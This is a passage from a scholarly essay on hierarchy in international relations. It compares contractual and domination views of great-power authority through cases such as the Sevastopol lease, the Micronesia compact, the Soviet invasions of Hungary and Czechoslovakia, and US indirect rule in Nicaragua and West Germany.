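Cooley and Spruyt divide the rest of sovereignty into control rights and use rights. Cooley (2000), in *Imperial Wreckage*, defines control rights as the formal rights to decide what happens to an asset, including whether to sell, lease or destroy it. Use rights entitle the holder to the benefits of operating the asset and oblige it to bear the costs.

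When the Soviet Union broke up, its Black Sea Fleet was based at Sevastopol, a port in newly independent Ukraine. In 1997, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would keep the control rights, and Russia explicitly recognized that the port was Ukrainian. Russia received the use rights to much of the harbor for twenty years in return for about $98 million a year, which Ukraine put toward its debts to Russia. Russia could station no more than 25,000 personnel there and could not bring nuclear weapons.

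Cooley found that Russia, to the surprise of many observers, leased bases, communications stations and the Baikonur space launch site in Kazakhstan from the former Soviet republics. Williamson's argument suggested that Russia would instead take back direct control, because it had invested heavily in these facilities and could not replace them quickly. The leases were very similar, even though the host countries differed greatly in their strength relative to Russia and their hostility to it. Economists usually consider it inefficient to separate ownership from use, but Cooley thinks the leases were worth the inefficiency because the Russian military kept its facilities while the new governments could show their citizens that they had not surrendered any territory.

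The Sevastopol agreements did not clearly settle whether the fleet could fight a third country from Ukrainian soil. During the August 2008 war in Georgia, Russian ships sailed from Sevastopol to the Georgian coast. President Viktor Yushchenko of Ukraine, who sided with Georgia, ordered Russian vessels to give 72 hours' notice before crossing the border. Russia refused. As owner, Ukraine had a good legal claim to decide the question, but it had no practical way to stop the ships.

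In most cases Spruyt expects residual rights to matter more than this. He predicts that whoever holds them will bargain hard at the next renegotiation and win better terms, even against a much stronger partner. He says this has happened repeatedly between the United States and the small countries that host its bases. It happens most easily when the host has another partner available. In 2001 the United States began using an airfield at Karshi-Khanabad in Uzbekistan for the war in Afghanistan. After American officials criticized the Uzbek government for shooting protesters in May 2005, Uzbekistan expelled the Americans that July. Spruyt notes that Russia had already signaled it would offer security ties with less interference in Uzbek domestic affairs.

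A host can also overestimate its leverage, because its residual rights are worth only as much as it would cost the tenant to move. Russia paid Azerbaijan about $7 million a year for a missile-warning radar at Gabala. When the lease came up for renewal in 2012, Azerbaijan reportedly asked for $300 million. Russia left, since its new radar at Armavir, on its own territory, could do much of the same work.

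This qualifies Lake's use of troop deployments to measure American authority. Troops are good evidence that the United States has use rights, but they do not show who decides matters the agreement left open. If authority depends on who makes those decisions, Uzbekistan was never much of a subordinate, even though it hosted American aircraft.

### A worked example: the United States and Micronesia

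The Federated States of Micronesia are at the other extreme. The United States captured or bypassed the islands in its war against Japan, whose navy had a major base in Chuuk lagoon, and administered them from 1947 as a United Nations trust territory. In 1986 they became self-governing under a Compact of Free Association with the United States. The Marshall Islands and Palau signed similar compacts.

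| Term | What the compact and its related agreements provide |
| --- | --- |
| The United States gives | Defense on the same footing as its own citizens; $3.3 billion in aid from 2024 to 2043; the right of Micronesians to live, work and study in the United States without a visa; postal, weather and aviation services |
| Micronesia gives | "Full authority and responsibility for security and defense matters"; the exclusion of other countries' forces if the United States asks; sites for American bases, on terms to be agreed separately |
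| Micronesia keeps | Its domestic government and its own diplomacy, though it must consult the United States on foreign affairs |
| Duration | About twenty years at a time for aid; no fixed end for the exclusion of foreign forces |
| Who decides unforeseen security questions | The United States, after consultation |
| Changing the terms | The two governments renegotiate the aid when it expires; Micronesia can end the compact after a popular vote, but the exclusion of foreign forces lasts until both governments agree to end it |

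The United States holds the residual rights over security. Micronesia must refrain from any action that Washington "determines, after appropriate consultation," to be incompatible with American responsibility for defense. If a Chinese state company offered to rebuild an airfield on one of the islands, a situation the compact does not mention, American and Micronesian officials would have to consult, and then the United States would decide whether the project was incompatible with that responsibility. If it decided so, Micronesia would have to decline. Its leaders could take their objection to the American secretaries of state and defense in person, but they could not take it to arbitration, which covers aid and other civil matters, not defense.

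Washington has influenced such decisions without invoking the compact. In 2021 a World Bank-backed tender for an undersea cable to Micronesia, Nauru and Kiribati collapsed after the United States warned the island governments about a Chinese bidder. The United States, Japan and Australia later offered to pay for a cable themselves. Reports describe warnings, not a formal command. Because of the alternative cable, Micronesia gave up little by deferring to Washington, so the case is weak evidence of how it would respond to an order that required a large sacrifice.

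Both of Lake's variables fit the compact. No other islands could replace these for anyone who wanted to control that stretch of ocean, as the United States had learned in a campaign with heavy losses. Governing the relationship is also inexpensive. The aid averages $165 million a year, roughly a five-thousandth of the American defense budget, and the population of about 100,000 largely accepts the arrangement. In France both variables were reversed. The United States was able to move its troops and headquarters to West Germany and Belgium, and forcing a large country with its own nuclear weapons to accept American bases would have been ruinous.

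The Marshall Islands allow a further check because they contain a much more specific asset. The United States tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll and has the right to use it until 2066, with an option to extend to 2086. In the 2023 negotiations the Marshall Islands held out five months longer than Micronesia. They obtained $2.3 billion for a much smaller population, and so more per person, as one would expect of a host with something its partner cannot move. But they had another source of leverage, because the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices in the islands between 1946 and 1958 and the Marshallese negotiators pressed for compensation. We cannot tell from the settlement how much of the money was for the missile range.

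### Measuring the costs before the outcome

The theory faces a charge of circularity. Where hierarchy works, subordinates do not cheat, so nobody can observe how much harm cheating would have done. Nor can anyone observe the governance costs of an empire that a state decided not to build. An analyst could infer from a protectorate that opportunism must have been a serious danger, then cite that danger as the protectorate's cause, which would make the theory impossible to disprove.

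The best reply is to measure the factors that produce the costs, as they stood before the relationship took shape, rather than the costs themselves. An analyst can count the alternative sites for a base and estimate the price of moving it. Population, distance and the strength of local nationalism give some indication of governance costs. Archives also record what officials feared at the time.

Lake illustrated the 1996 theory by comparing the American alliance in Western Europe with Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Such measures give the comparison some independent content. Several Western European countries could host American forces, and their governments wanted them. Soviet planners wanted an unbroken belt of territory along the route by which Germany had invaded, and they had no substitute for Poland. But the measures do not show how much weight to give each cost. Soviet governance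 costs were high, as Hungary showed, and Lake has to assume that the danger of losing Eastern Europe outweighed them. Ideology could also explain Soviet control, but his two variables leave it out.

Later work has tested other parts of the account more than this one. Lake's 2007 statistical finding that subordinates spend less on defense concerns the effects of hierarchy and does not explain why a particular hierarchy arose. In *Indirect Rule*, Lake returns to the causes and compares American involvement in the Caribbean and Central America, Western Europe and the Arab Middle East. He concludes that the United States was more likely to rule through local allies where it had large specific assets at risk and governance costs were low, which is an updated version of the 1996 argument. With three regions and one dominant state, though, it is hard to separate these causes from other differences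 between the regions.

The Russian leases come closer to a real test of the theory because observers could assess the assets before they knew the outcome. For a while they counted against a simple version of it, because the assets were highly specific and Russia still did not take control. High governance costs are a plausible explanation. Russia's economy had shrunk by about 40 percent in the 1990s, and its army had lost a war in Chechnya, inside its own borders, so it could hardly have ruled Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

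In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, including Sevastopol, a few weeks after a revolution had brought a pro-Western government to power in Kyiv. One could argue that Russia now expected eviction from a port it could not replace, and had become strong enough to prevent it. But Russian leaders also appealed to history, national identity and the threat of NATO, and a port cannot explain the scale of the full invasion in 2022. Russia's launch site at Baikonur in Kazakhstan was just as specific an asset, but the Kazakh government did not threaten to end the lease, and Russia reduced its dependence by building its own launch site at Vostochny. It still rents Baikonur under a lease that runs to 2050.

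Spruyt makes a smaller claim. He takes governments' initial preferences as given and admits that his theory does not explain them. He predicts who will gain at the next renegotiation, which is easier to check because researchers can often learn from the agreement who holds the residual rights before talks begin. Ukraine held them at Sevastopol, and in 2010 it extended Russia's lease to 2042 in exchange for a discount of up to 30 percent on Russian gas. Four years later, Russia used troops already in the port to help seize Crimea, then canceled the lease.

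## The domination view: could a subordinate refuse or leave?

Ukraine's legal rights at Sevastopol did not stop Russia from taking the port. Critics of the contractual view regard Crimea as an extreme case. They argue that many arrangements that look like exchanges last because the weaker state cannot leave, so its acceptance is weak evidence that the stronger state has authority.

### What acceptance proves

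The acceptance condition, V − S ≥ U, does not depend on why the subordinate's outside option U has the value it does. In the earlier example, with V at 12 and U at 4, the subordinate would cede rights worth up to 8. If the dominant state threatens to respond to a refusal by closing its market and arming a hostile neighbor, and this lowers U to 0, the subordinate will cede rights worth up to 12, although it receives no more order than before.

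| If the subordinate refuses | U | Most it will cede (S) | What it keeps (V − S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dominant state leaves it alone | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| The dominant state closes its market and arms a neighbor | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| The dominant state invades | −10 | 22 | −10 |

In the last row, the subordinate gives up rights worth almost twice the order it gets. It would still give up rights worth 10 if it got no order at all, like a driver who hands a robber his wallet. Lake excludes robbery by requiring that the ruled believe they have a duty to comply, but robbery can still satisfy the inequality.

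One repair is to fix U at what the subordinate would get if the dominant state left it alone, which is 4 in all three rows. Any arrangement with S above 8 would then fail the test, even if the subordinate signed readily. This works well enough for outright threats, but it is harder to apply when a strong state changes everyone's circumstances without threatening anyone.

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber studied such cases in *Ruling the World* (2000), and called the ability behind them go-it-alone power. A few states set up an arrangement that suits them, which removes the old status quo for everyone else. The others may then join voluntarily even though they expect to be worse off than before it existed. One of his main examples is the North American Free Trade Agreement. After the United States and Canada agreed on free trade in 1988, Mexican exporters risked losing ground in their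 largest market. On Gruber's reading, Mexico's leaders would have preferred the world before that agreement but could not return to it, so in 1990 they sought a deal of their own.

The neighbor that joined the regional order only because the dominant state had made staying outside worse was in much the same position. It chose rationally and went from 9 to 7. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber for explaining why states join institutions that the balance of power suggests they should avoid, though he rejects Gruber's explanation for the spread of institutions in general. Gruber's account of why states join is enough to damage the contractual view, because it means that voluntary entry does not prove mutual gain. But voluntary entry does not prove domination either, since Mexico could have stayed out and the United States would not have punished it.

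The sociologist Charles Tilly made a harsher comparison, between governments and protection rackets, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). He observed that "protection" can mean a powerful friend's shelter or a local strongman's demand for tribute, depending on where the danger comes from. A racketeer charges for protection from a danger he creates, whereas a legitimate protector does little to create the danger and ideally charges no more than his competitors. Governments often provoke or invent the threats from which they protect their citizens, so by this definition many of them run rackets.

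Tilly was writing about European rulers and their subjects, but his test also applies to states. In 1949 Western Europe wanted protection from a Soviet army that the United States had not put there. Eastern European governments also had protection, from a Germany that had recently invaded them, but the Soviet army itself was the nearest danger to any of them that wanted to change course.

A protected party's profit does not show that it could have refused the protection. Tilly takes an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince spends 50 on armed force and collects 75 in taxes, keeping 25 as tribute. One of his merchants pays 10 for access to world markets while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15. The merchant gains 5 over his rivals, even though the prince overcharges his subjects by half. Tilly also criticizes Lane for dismissing the objection that this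 is a forced sale. Lane argues that a taxpayer can always refuse and take the consequences, but by that standard anyone who pays under threat has a choice.

Tilly's history gives Lake some support, though Tilly warned that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name." When ordinary Europeans resisted, rulers who needed their money and sons conceded courts, representative assemblies and guarantees of rights, so a relationship that began as a racket could acquire limits.

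### Domination in place of coercion

The debate over American leadership after 1945 had stalled over whether weaker states consented to it. G. John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), held that the United States won their consent by binding itself through institutions. Randall Schweller replied that great powers, including liberal democracies, use their power to pursue their interests, that the postwar order rested on a heavily skewed balance of power, and that the United States had shown little restraint in Southeast Asia and Latin America. Both could cite the same compliant allies as evidence, since a weak state may go along with a strong one because it likes the terms or because it fears the consequences of refusing.

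Alexander Lanoszka (2013), in *Beyond consent and coercion*, argues against classifying hierarchies by their balance of consent and coercion. Lanoszka gives three reasons in an earlier draft, *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* (2011). Nobody can say how much coercion turns a benevolent leader into a coercive one. Every democracy punishes tax evaders, so using coercion does not make a ruler bad. And subordinates may consent under the threat of force, so their consent does not show that a ruler is good.

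He replaces consent with an idea from republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American Republican Party. The philosopher Philip Pettit, its best-known modern proponent, began with a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. It would be absurd to call this slave free, so freedom must be more than the absence of interference. Pettit concluded that people are unfree when others can interfere with them at will and with little consequence to themselves, whether or not they ever do.

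Smith (2013), in *A Leap into Darkness*, illustrates this with a fortified apartment block whose only exit locks every night. A man in a sealed office opens it each morning by pressing a button. In one version he always presses it. In another he makes the residents dance first, and in a third he makes them exercise, for their own good. Smith holds that he dominates them in all three, because which version they live in depends only on his inclination. In a fourth version he has the same button, but he watches for danger and unlocks the door when it is safe, and he is accountable to the residents, who can vote to replace him.

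Smith adds that some people obey the powerful because they are forced to, some because they fear they would be, and some because long exposure to unchecked power has taught them deference. The acceptance that Lake treats as the source of authority could therefore be an effect of domination. When Central American republics rushed to follow Washington into the Second World War, they may have felt a real duty, but that feeling would not show that the relationship deserved it.

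On Lanoszka's account, three features of domination keep a subordinate from being a party to a contract:

- Its freedom to choose depends on what the stronger state happens to want, whereas a contracting party has some choices that the other side must respect.
- The stronger state can assert its supremacy whenever it likes, and possibly however it likes. A contract limits both the occasions and the means.
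- It cannot leave peacefully by its own decision. A contract ends when its term expires or when a party lawfully withdraws.

Lanoszka's alternative to domination is a hierarchy that resembles a power of attorney, a phrase he takes from Pettit. A lawyer who controls a client's finances may refuse to release money for a bad investment. The lawyer interferes with the client, but she granted that authority for a purpose she chose, and she can revoke it. A dominant state with this kind of authority may coerce its subordinates to advance a goal they have agreed on. He places American relations with Western Europe in this category and Soviet relations with Central and Eastern Europe under domination.

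Events in early November 1956 support his claim that coercion alone does not separate the two blocs. As Soviet tanks entered Budapest, the United States forced Britain to stop its invasion of Egypt by withholding the financial support Britain needed to defend the pound. But Suez does not fit the power of attorney analogy well, because Britain had never authorized Washington to veto its wars in the Middle East. If the relationship was still not domination, the reason must be that Britain could have left it.

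Lanoszka has good reason to rely on a subordinate's ability to leave, because without it republican theory counts too many relationships as domination. Pettit's slave is unfree because of what his master could do, and the United States could have ruined New Zealand's economy at any time since 1945. Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, follows this reasoning and concludes that individuals can be free from domination only if all nations become equally powerful or all join under a global sovereign. By that standard every small state is dominated, and the theory cannot distinguish New Zealand's relationship with the United States from Hungary's with the Soviet Union.

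One way to tell them apart is to look at what the dominant state would lose by interfering. In Pettit's full description of domination, the powerful party can interfere without difficulty or retaliation. A dominant state that would lose other allies, bases or domestic support by punishing a defector is under some restraint, even if no law restrains it. Lanoszka concedes in the draft that domination is a status nobody can observe directly, but we can still look at what happened when a state refused.

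### Lake's reply and two invasions

Lake defends American coercion, as in the Dominican Republic and Cuba, on the grounds that it enforces rules the subordinates as a group accept. He also thinks authority can have violent origins, and in a 2008 exchange with Paul MacDonald he pointed out that conquest created most of today's nation-states, which later became legitimate to their citizens. Lanoszka answers that, however the relationship began, the subordinate must now be able to act without an outside state having power over its choices. He adds that Lake assumes, without investigating, that states entered American hierarchies voluntarily.

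Hungary in 1956 is a hard test of Lake's reply. After an uprising began in Budapest on October 23, Imre Nagy, a reform communist, became prime minister and brought other parties into the government. On November 1 he declared Hungary neutral and announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its satellites. Soviet forces attacked on November 4 and installed János Kádár in Nagy's place. About 2,500 Hungarians died, some 200,000 fled abroad, and Kádár's government hanged Nagy in 1958.

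Soviet leaders decided on October 31 to invade Hungary, the day before Nagy announced its withdrawal from the Warsaw Pact. His announcement was partly a response to the troops already crossing the border. Moscow would not tolerate the end of communist rule, whether or not Hungary stayed in the alliance.

The historian Laurien Crump argues that the Soviet invasion of Hungary was neither inevitable nor wholly unilateral, and that Khrushchev tried to legitimate it through bilateral and multilateral consultations with other communist governments. Their leaders shared his interest in sacrificing Hungarian sovereignty to protect the communist monopoly on power. By Lake's collective standard, the Soviet Union was disciplining a wayward member on behalf of a community that accepted the rule.

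Few people would call this rightful authority, and Lake does not want to. According to Lanoszka's draft, he has acknowledged that his theory may not fit Soviet relations with the satellites. But he needs a reason to exclude them, and the collective standard does not provide one. Tilly, borrowing from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, treated legitimacy as the probability that other power holders will confirm an authority's decisions. He added that they are more likely to confirm the decisions of someone who controls a lot of force. They may do so because they fear retaliation or want stability, even if they do not think the decisions are right.

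We still need to know whether the governments that approved could have refused. When Khrushchev consulted the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, Gomułka opposed the invasion, and it went ahead. The Organization of American States does look different, because five governments openly voted against the force for the Dominican Republic and suffered little for it. This gives Lake some support, but because the governments were free to dissent, which is a republican criterion, and not because the majority was large.

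In 1968, Czechoslovakia refused much less than Hungary had. Its party leader, Alexander Dubček, abolished censorship and promised a more open socialism, but repeatedly affirmed his loyalty to the Warsaw Pact. On the night of August 20, Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded. More than a hundred civilians died in the months that followed. The party replaced Dubček in April 1969 and then purged several hundred thousand members. Soviet troops, not previously based in the country, stayed until 1991. According to the Wilson Center's *Warsaw Pact*, the historian Mark Kramer noted that the alliance was only ever used against internal enemies, in Czechoslovakia and in the threat to invade Poland in 1981.

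A reader of the treaties alone would not have predicted the difference between the blocs. Members of the Warsaw Treaty promised not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, and the treaty ran for twenty years, so no member could lawfully leave before 1975. The North Atlantic Treaty also barred withdrawal for its first twenty years.

Two members of the Pact defied Moscow and survived, which complicates Lanoszka's classification. In April 1964 Romania issued what became known as its declaration of independence, demanding equality and non-interference among communist states. Watts says it aimed to remove any supranational control over the non-Soviet members. Romania also refused to join the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia and publicly condemned it. Albania went further, breaking with Moscow in 1961. It lost its Soviet aid and advisers and found a new patron in China. It formally left the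 Pact in September 1968, and Moscow did not send troops in response.

Lanoszka can say that a master's tolerance does not free a slave, as he argues about Mytilene, a city that revolted against Athens in 428 BC. The Athenians voted to massacre its men and changed their minds the next day, but the reprieve only made it clearer that the city's fate was theirs to decide. This fits Romania, where Moscow probably tolerated a foreign policy it disliked because the party kept tight control at home. It fits Albania less well. Albania withdrew unilaterally and peacefully, as his definition of a contract requires. It also shared no border with any other member of the Pact, so an invasion would have been far more difficult. The difficulty of stopping a state from leaving could evidently differ a good deal within one bloc.

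*We All Fall Down*, which draws on Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish and Romanian archives, finds that Eastern European policymakers themselves decided to destroy the Warsaw Pact. They could act on that decision because Mikhail Gorbachev had shown in 1989 that he would not send in the army to save communist governments. The pact dissolved in July 1991.

### Refusing the United States

In March 1966, de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and gave the allies about a year to remove their headquarters and troops. President Johnson held back advisers who wanted a harsher response and told his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that when a man asks you to leave his house, you tip your hat and go. France gave up its part in NATO's joint military planning and took on more of its own defense, including an expensive nuclear force.

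France lost little protection. It remained a party to the treaty, and any Soviet attack would still have had to come through West Germany, where American troops stood in its way. In 1967 French and NATO commanders worked out plans for fighting together. In terms of the condition, de Gaulle lowered S and kept most of V. This was an excellent outcome for France, but few other states had the geography to achieve it.

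New Zealand refused something smaller, but the United States punished it more severely. David Lange's Labour government, which took office in July 1984, had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The United States would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried them, so in February 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. It did not try to leave ANZUS, its 1951 security treaty with the United States and Australia. Washington cancelled exercises, cut back the intelligence it shared, restricted high-level contacts, and in August 1986 suspended its security obligations to New Zealand.

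The American government did not impose trade sanctions, although New Zealand's farmers feared them and Congress heard proposals for them. New Zealand wrote its nuclear ban into law in 1987. Relations recovered slowly, and in 2016 an American warship visited for the first time in more than thirty years, with the ban still in force. New Zealand is far from any likely attacker, so the suspended guarantee mattered less to it than it would have to most allies.

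In the Philippines the relationship had begun in conditions that a republican would find suspect. The United States had ruled the islands since 1898. When it granted independence in 1946, Manila was in ruins, and Congress made much of the money for war damage conditional on a constitutional amendment that gave Americans equal rights to exploit Filipino resources. The 1947 agreement on military bases was to last 99 years, but a 1966 amendment moved its end forward to 1991.

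President Corazon Aquino's government then negotiated a new treaty, under which the United States would keep the naval base at Subic Bay for ten years and pay $203 million a year. Ratification required 16 votes in the Philippine Senate, which rejected the treaty by 12 votes to 11 on September 16, 1991. The last American forces left Subic in November 1992. The Philippines lost the payments, tens of thousands of jobs and much of its American military aid. In 1995, China built structures on Mischief Reef, which the Philippines claims. Some Filipinos blamed the American departure, though no one can show that American ships at Subic would have prevented the construction. The 1951 mutual defense treaty remained in force, and in 1999 the Senate approved an agreement that let American forces visit again.

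The states that refused lost substantial money and security, but nearly all of the loss came from the United States withdrawing something it had supplied. Washington reduced V and left U roughly where it would have been without any American involvement, whereas the Soviet Union drove U far below that level in Budapest and Prague. The fixed baseline was meant to capture this distinction, and Lanoszka's contrast holds up well in these cases. Lake's view also does well, since a supplier may stop delivering to a customer who stops paying.

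A skeptic would point out that the American cases were easy. France was too strong to punish, and the United States could move its headquarters elsewhere. New Zealand had no bases that Washington needed. By the time the Philippine Senate voted, the Cold War was ending, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo that June had already wrecked Clark Air Base, the other large American installation. These cases don't show that a dominant state would let go of something it badly wanted to keep.

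### The Caribbean

The United States behaved differently close to home. Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, expropriated land from the American-owned United Fruit Company after 1952 and worked with the country's communists. In March 1954 the American states voted 17 to 1, with two abstentions, for a resolution treating communist control of any of them as a threat to all. In June a small exile force that the Central Intelligence Agency had trained and armed crossed the border, the army refused to fight for Árbenz, and he resigned. The new government reversed the land reform. A civil war from 1960 to 1996 left about 200,000 people dead or missing.

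Like Czechoslovakia, Guatemala had not left any alliance. Its powerful neighbor considered its domestic policies dangerous and removed its government with the prior endorsement of a regional body. The official American and Soviet justifications also came to resemble each other. In May 1965, after landing troops in the Dominican Republic, Johnson declared that the American nations would not "permit the establishment of another Communist government in the Western Hemisphere." In November 1968, Leonid Brezhnev told Polish communists that a threat to socialism in one country concerned all socialist countries. Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband argued in *Word Politics* (1971) that the American doctrine had helped prepare the ground for the Soviet one.

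The resemblance has limits. The United States did not keep an army in Guatemala for two decades or require every government in the region to copy its institutions, and Mexico kept its embassy in Havana without serious punishment. Panama negotiated the return of the Canal Zone in 1977 and took over the canal at the end of 1999. But the region had no equivalent of de Gaulle, and a small Caribbean or Central American government that moved toward the Soviet Union could reasonably expect Washington to try to remove it.

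This is awkward for both Lake and Lanoszka, because Lake's best evidence of a sense of duty comes from the governments that could least safely refuse. Western Europe provides better evidence for the contractual view, because its governments had more freedom to refuse and most still chose to stay.

A subordinate may also be able to end some of the dominant state's rights but not others. Cuba leased Guantánamo Bay to the United States in 1903, soon after American troops left and while American law claimed a right to intervene on the island. Under a 1934 treaty, the lease continues until both governments agree to end it or the United States abandons the base. Cuba's government has demanded the bay back since soon after the 1959 revolution and refuses to cash the annual rent checks of about $4,000. Micronesia also needs American agreement to end its exclusion of third countries' forces. Micronesians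 approved that term in a plebiscite, so few would equate their situation with Cuba's in 1903. Still, neither country alone can end the right that Washington values most.

Western membership also does not guarantee that the American pattern will last. In January 2025, shortly before his second term began, Donald Trump declined to rule out using military force to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. *The Republican Moment* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, lists Greenland with Ukraine among the democracies whose self-determination great powers feel free to threaten. The great powers acted very differently in the two cases, but the threat to Greenland came from the country whose protection Denmark, a founding member of NATO, had relied on since 1949.

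## Who inside the subordinate state makes the bargain?

In 1991 the Philippine Senate refused to keep the American bases, although eleven senators voted to keep them. The refusal attributed to "the Philippines" was one coalition of politicians defeating another. The contractual view and the domination view both treat the subordinate state as a single party that accepts or refuses. Other scholars agree that some states have authority over others but doubt that a whole nation ever bargains over it. Lake moved toward this position when he revised his view in *Indirect Rule* (2024).

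### Díaz and Adenauer

Lake (2020) introduced the idea with two leaders in *How to Run an Empire*, slides about the book while it was still a draft. They were Adolfo Díaz, twice president of Nicaragua between 1911 and 1929, and Konrad Adenauer, chancellor of West Germany from 1949 to 1963.

Díaz had worked for an American mining company and came to power after a revolt the United States had helped. When his war minister rebelled in 1912, Díaz asked Washington for troops, and more than 2,000 marines and sailors put the rebellion down. About a hundred marines stayed in the capital until 1925. In August 1914 his government sold the sole right to dig a canal through Nicaragua to the United States for $3 million. The Panama Canal opened that month, so Washington was mainly paying to keep anyone else from building a second one. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, worried privately that marines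 were keeping in office a president whom most Nicaraguans did not support.

Adenauer wanted to rearm West Germany and tie it to the Western powers. The Social Democrats feared that this would make reunification with the East impossible, and in 1949 their leader, Kurt Schumacher, called Adenauer the "Chancellor of the Allies." Days before the 1953 election, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that a defeat for Adenauer would be disastrous for Germany. Adenauer's party won 45 percent of the vote, up from 31 percent four years earlier.

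Lake argues that the United States ruled Germany and Nicaragua by the same method. It found a local group whose goals were already close to its own and gave that group political support in return for the policies it preferred. The German group was large enough to win elections, while the Nicaraguan group needed U.S. marines. Lake concludes that indirect rule through a small group will be autocratic and illegitimate, while rule through a large group is compatible with democracy and looks from outside like a voluntary relationship or no hierarchy at all.

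### How support buys policy

Lake represents policy as a position on a line from 0 to 1, which might stand for how far a government goes to accommodate American bases or investors. The opposition prefers 0, the dominant state prefers 1, and the allied group prefers a point in between, called *a*. Each is worse off the further policy lies from its preferred point. Lake also multiplies the dominant state's payoff by σ, the specific assets it has at risk, so it cares more about a country with a canal than about one with nothing it needs.

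If the dominant state stays out, policy settles at

x = λπ

where π is the effort the allied group puts into influencing policy and λ is the competence of its leader. Lake calls this domestic rule. The dominant state can add support, γ, and policy then moves to

x = λ(π + γ)

Some of the support helps the group suppress its opponents, and some may be a side payment to the group itself. The total, γ, is the dominant state's governance cost. The following example uses the invented values *a* = 0.6, π = 0.4, λ = 0.75, σ = 4 and γ = 0.4.

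| | Without support | With support | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Allied group (0 is its best outcome) | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Opposition (1 is its best outcome) | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Dominant state (4 × policy, minus support) | 1.2 | 2.0 | +0.8 |

Each unit of support moves policy by λ, and each unit of policy is worth σ to the dominant state, so support is worthwhile only if σ × λ is more than 1. If σ were 1 instead of 4, the dominant state would lose 0.1 by helping. High governance costs can also make support a net loss. If the opposition were so strong that moving policy to 0.6 took support of 1.5, the dominant state would end up with 0.9, less than the 1.2 it gets by doing nothing.

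The leader matters too. If λ fell to 0.2, no amount of support would be worthwhile, even with stakes this large. The dominant state might then try to replace the leader or go to war. If it were certain to win and impose its preferred policy, war would be worth 4 minus its cost, which is better than the arrangement in the table if the cost is below 2. Lake therefore expects coercion where the cost of war is low and victory is likely.

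At 0.6 the allied group has its preferred policy. The dominant state would like to go further, and the group will agree only if the side payment covers its loss from accepting a policy that it too dislikes.

### Why allies produce anti-Americans

In the example, the opposition loses 0.3 and knows which foreign government is responsible. Lake explains anti-Americanism this way, without appealing to culture or envy. In a review of the book, the political scientist Benjamin Fordham credits it with explaining why resentment of the United States can run high in countries that are formally its allies, and why American efforts to promote democracy have been half-hearted. Promoting democracy is risky for the United States because a free election might let the opposition move policy back.

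Iran lies outside the three regions Lake studies, but it shows the sequence clearly. The United States and Britain helped restore the shah's power in a 1953 coup. In October 1964 his government pushed a law through parliament, by 70 votes to 62, that gave American military personnel immunity from Iranian courts. Within two weeks parliament also approved a $200 million American-backed loan for arms. The cleric Ruhollah Khomeini told his followers that the government had sold the country's independence, and the shah sent him into exile. Khomeini returned in February 1979 as the leader of a revolution.

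Indirect rule has other drawbacks. Fordham mentions the expense of keeping the ally in power and the danger that the ally will drag its patron into unwanted conflicts. In a talk reported by Clark University, Lake described another problem, using Afghan President Hamid Karzai as his example. The United States wanted a legitimate Afghan state, but to ensure loyalty it propped up a weak leader who inspired little confidence among Afghans. "We can't get both," Lake said. Karzai was not always loyal, either. In late 2013 he refused to sign an agreement that would let American troops stay, and the United States had to wait for his successor, Ashraf Ghani, whose government signed it the day after he took office.

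### Three regions

The table shows how Lake coded his three regions in 2020. His entries for the Middle East were tentative. He coded the specific assets at risk as high in all three regions.

| | Caribbean basin, 1898–1932 | Western Europe, 1945–1955 | Middle East, 1990–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How close the allied group's preferences are to American ones | Moderate | High | Low |
| Power of the allied group at home | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |
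| Competence of the leader | Low to moderate | High | Moderate |
| Governance costs | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost of replacing the leader | Low | High | Moderate |
| Predicted outcome | Indirect rule, with frequent changes of leader and occasional coercion | Indirect rule, possibly domestic rule | Indirect rule; coercion or domestic rule if governance costs are high enough |

The comparison cannot show that large stakes cause indirect rule, because the stakes were high in every region. Testing that claim would require a region where the United States had little at risk and left local politics alone. The comparison is more useful for explaining what kind of government indirect rule produces.

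Lake had worked on this question for a decade before the book. His article *Legitimating Power* (2013) compares the same regions by how far the median citizen's preferences lie from American policy and how much the country gains from hierarchy. In Western Europe the gains were large and the public's preferences were close to American policy, so governments could accept American leadership and still win elections. In Central America the gains were small and the public's preferences were distant, so hierarchy required autocracy, and the governing elite kept most of the benefits. Lake thought the Middle East resembled Central America. He expected that building effective hierarchies there would require so much from the United States that it would do better to retrench.

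Bahrain is the kind of case he had in mind. The American Fifth Fleet has its headquarters there, and a Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population. When large crowds demanded political reform in early 2011, Saudi and Emirati forces crossed into the country to support the government, which crushed the protests. The United States criticized the crackdown and delayed some arms sales but kept the fleet there.

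West Germany's bargain survived after the group that made it lost office, which Bahrain's has never had to do. The Social Democrats announced in 1960 that they accepted West Germany's membership of NATO. In 1969 they won the chancellorship from the group that Adenauer's opponents had accused of serving foreign powers, and they stayed in the alliance. In Nicaragua, by contrast, the Sandinistas, who took their name from a rebel who had fought the US Marines, overthrew the ruling family in 1979, and relations with Washington collapsed within two years.

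Washington also worked to build friendly majorities in Europe. In 1948 it secretly funded Italy's Christian Democrats and warned that a Communist government would receive no Marshall Plan aid. In western Germany the occupying powers decided which parties and newspapers could operate. Zürn calls *Indirect Rule* one of the five most significant theoretical contributions to the field in two decades, but he objects that its focus on actors and their preferences plays down where those preferences came from. If a dominant state helps to shape what the median citizen wants, it is partly responsible when that citizen's preferences are close to its own.

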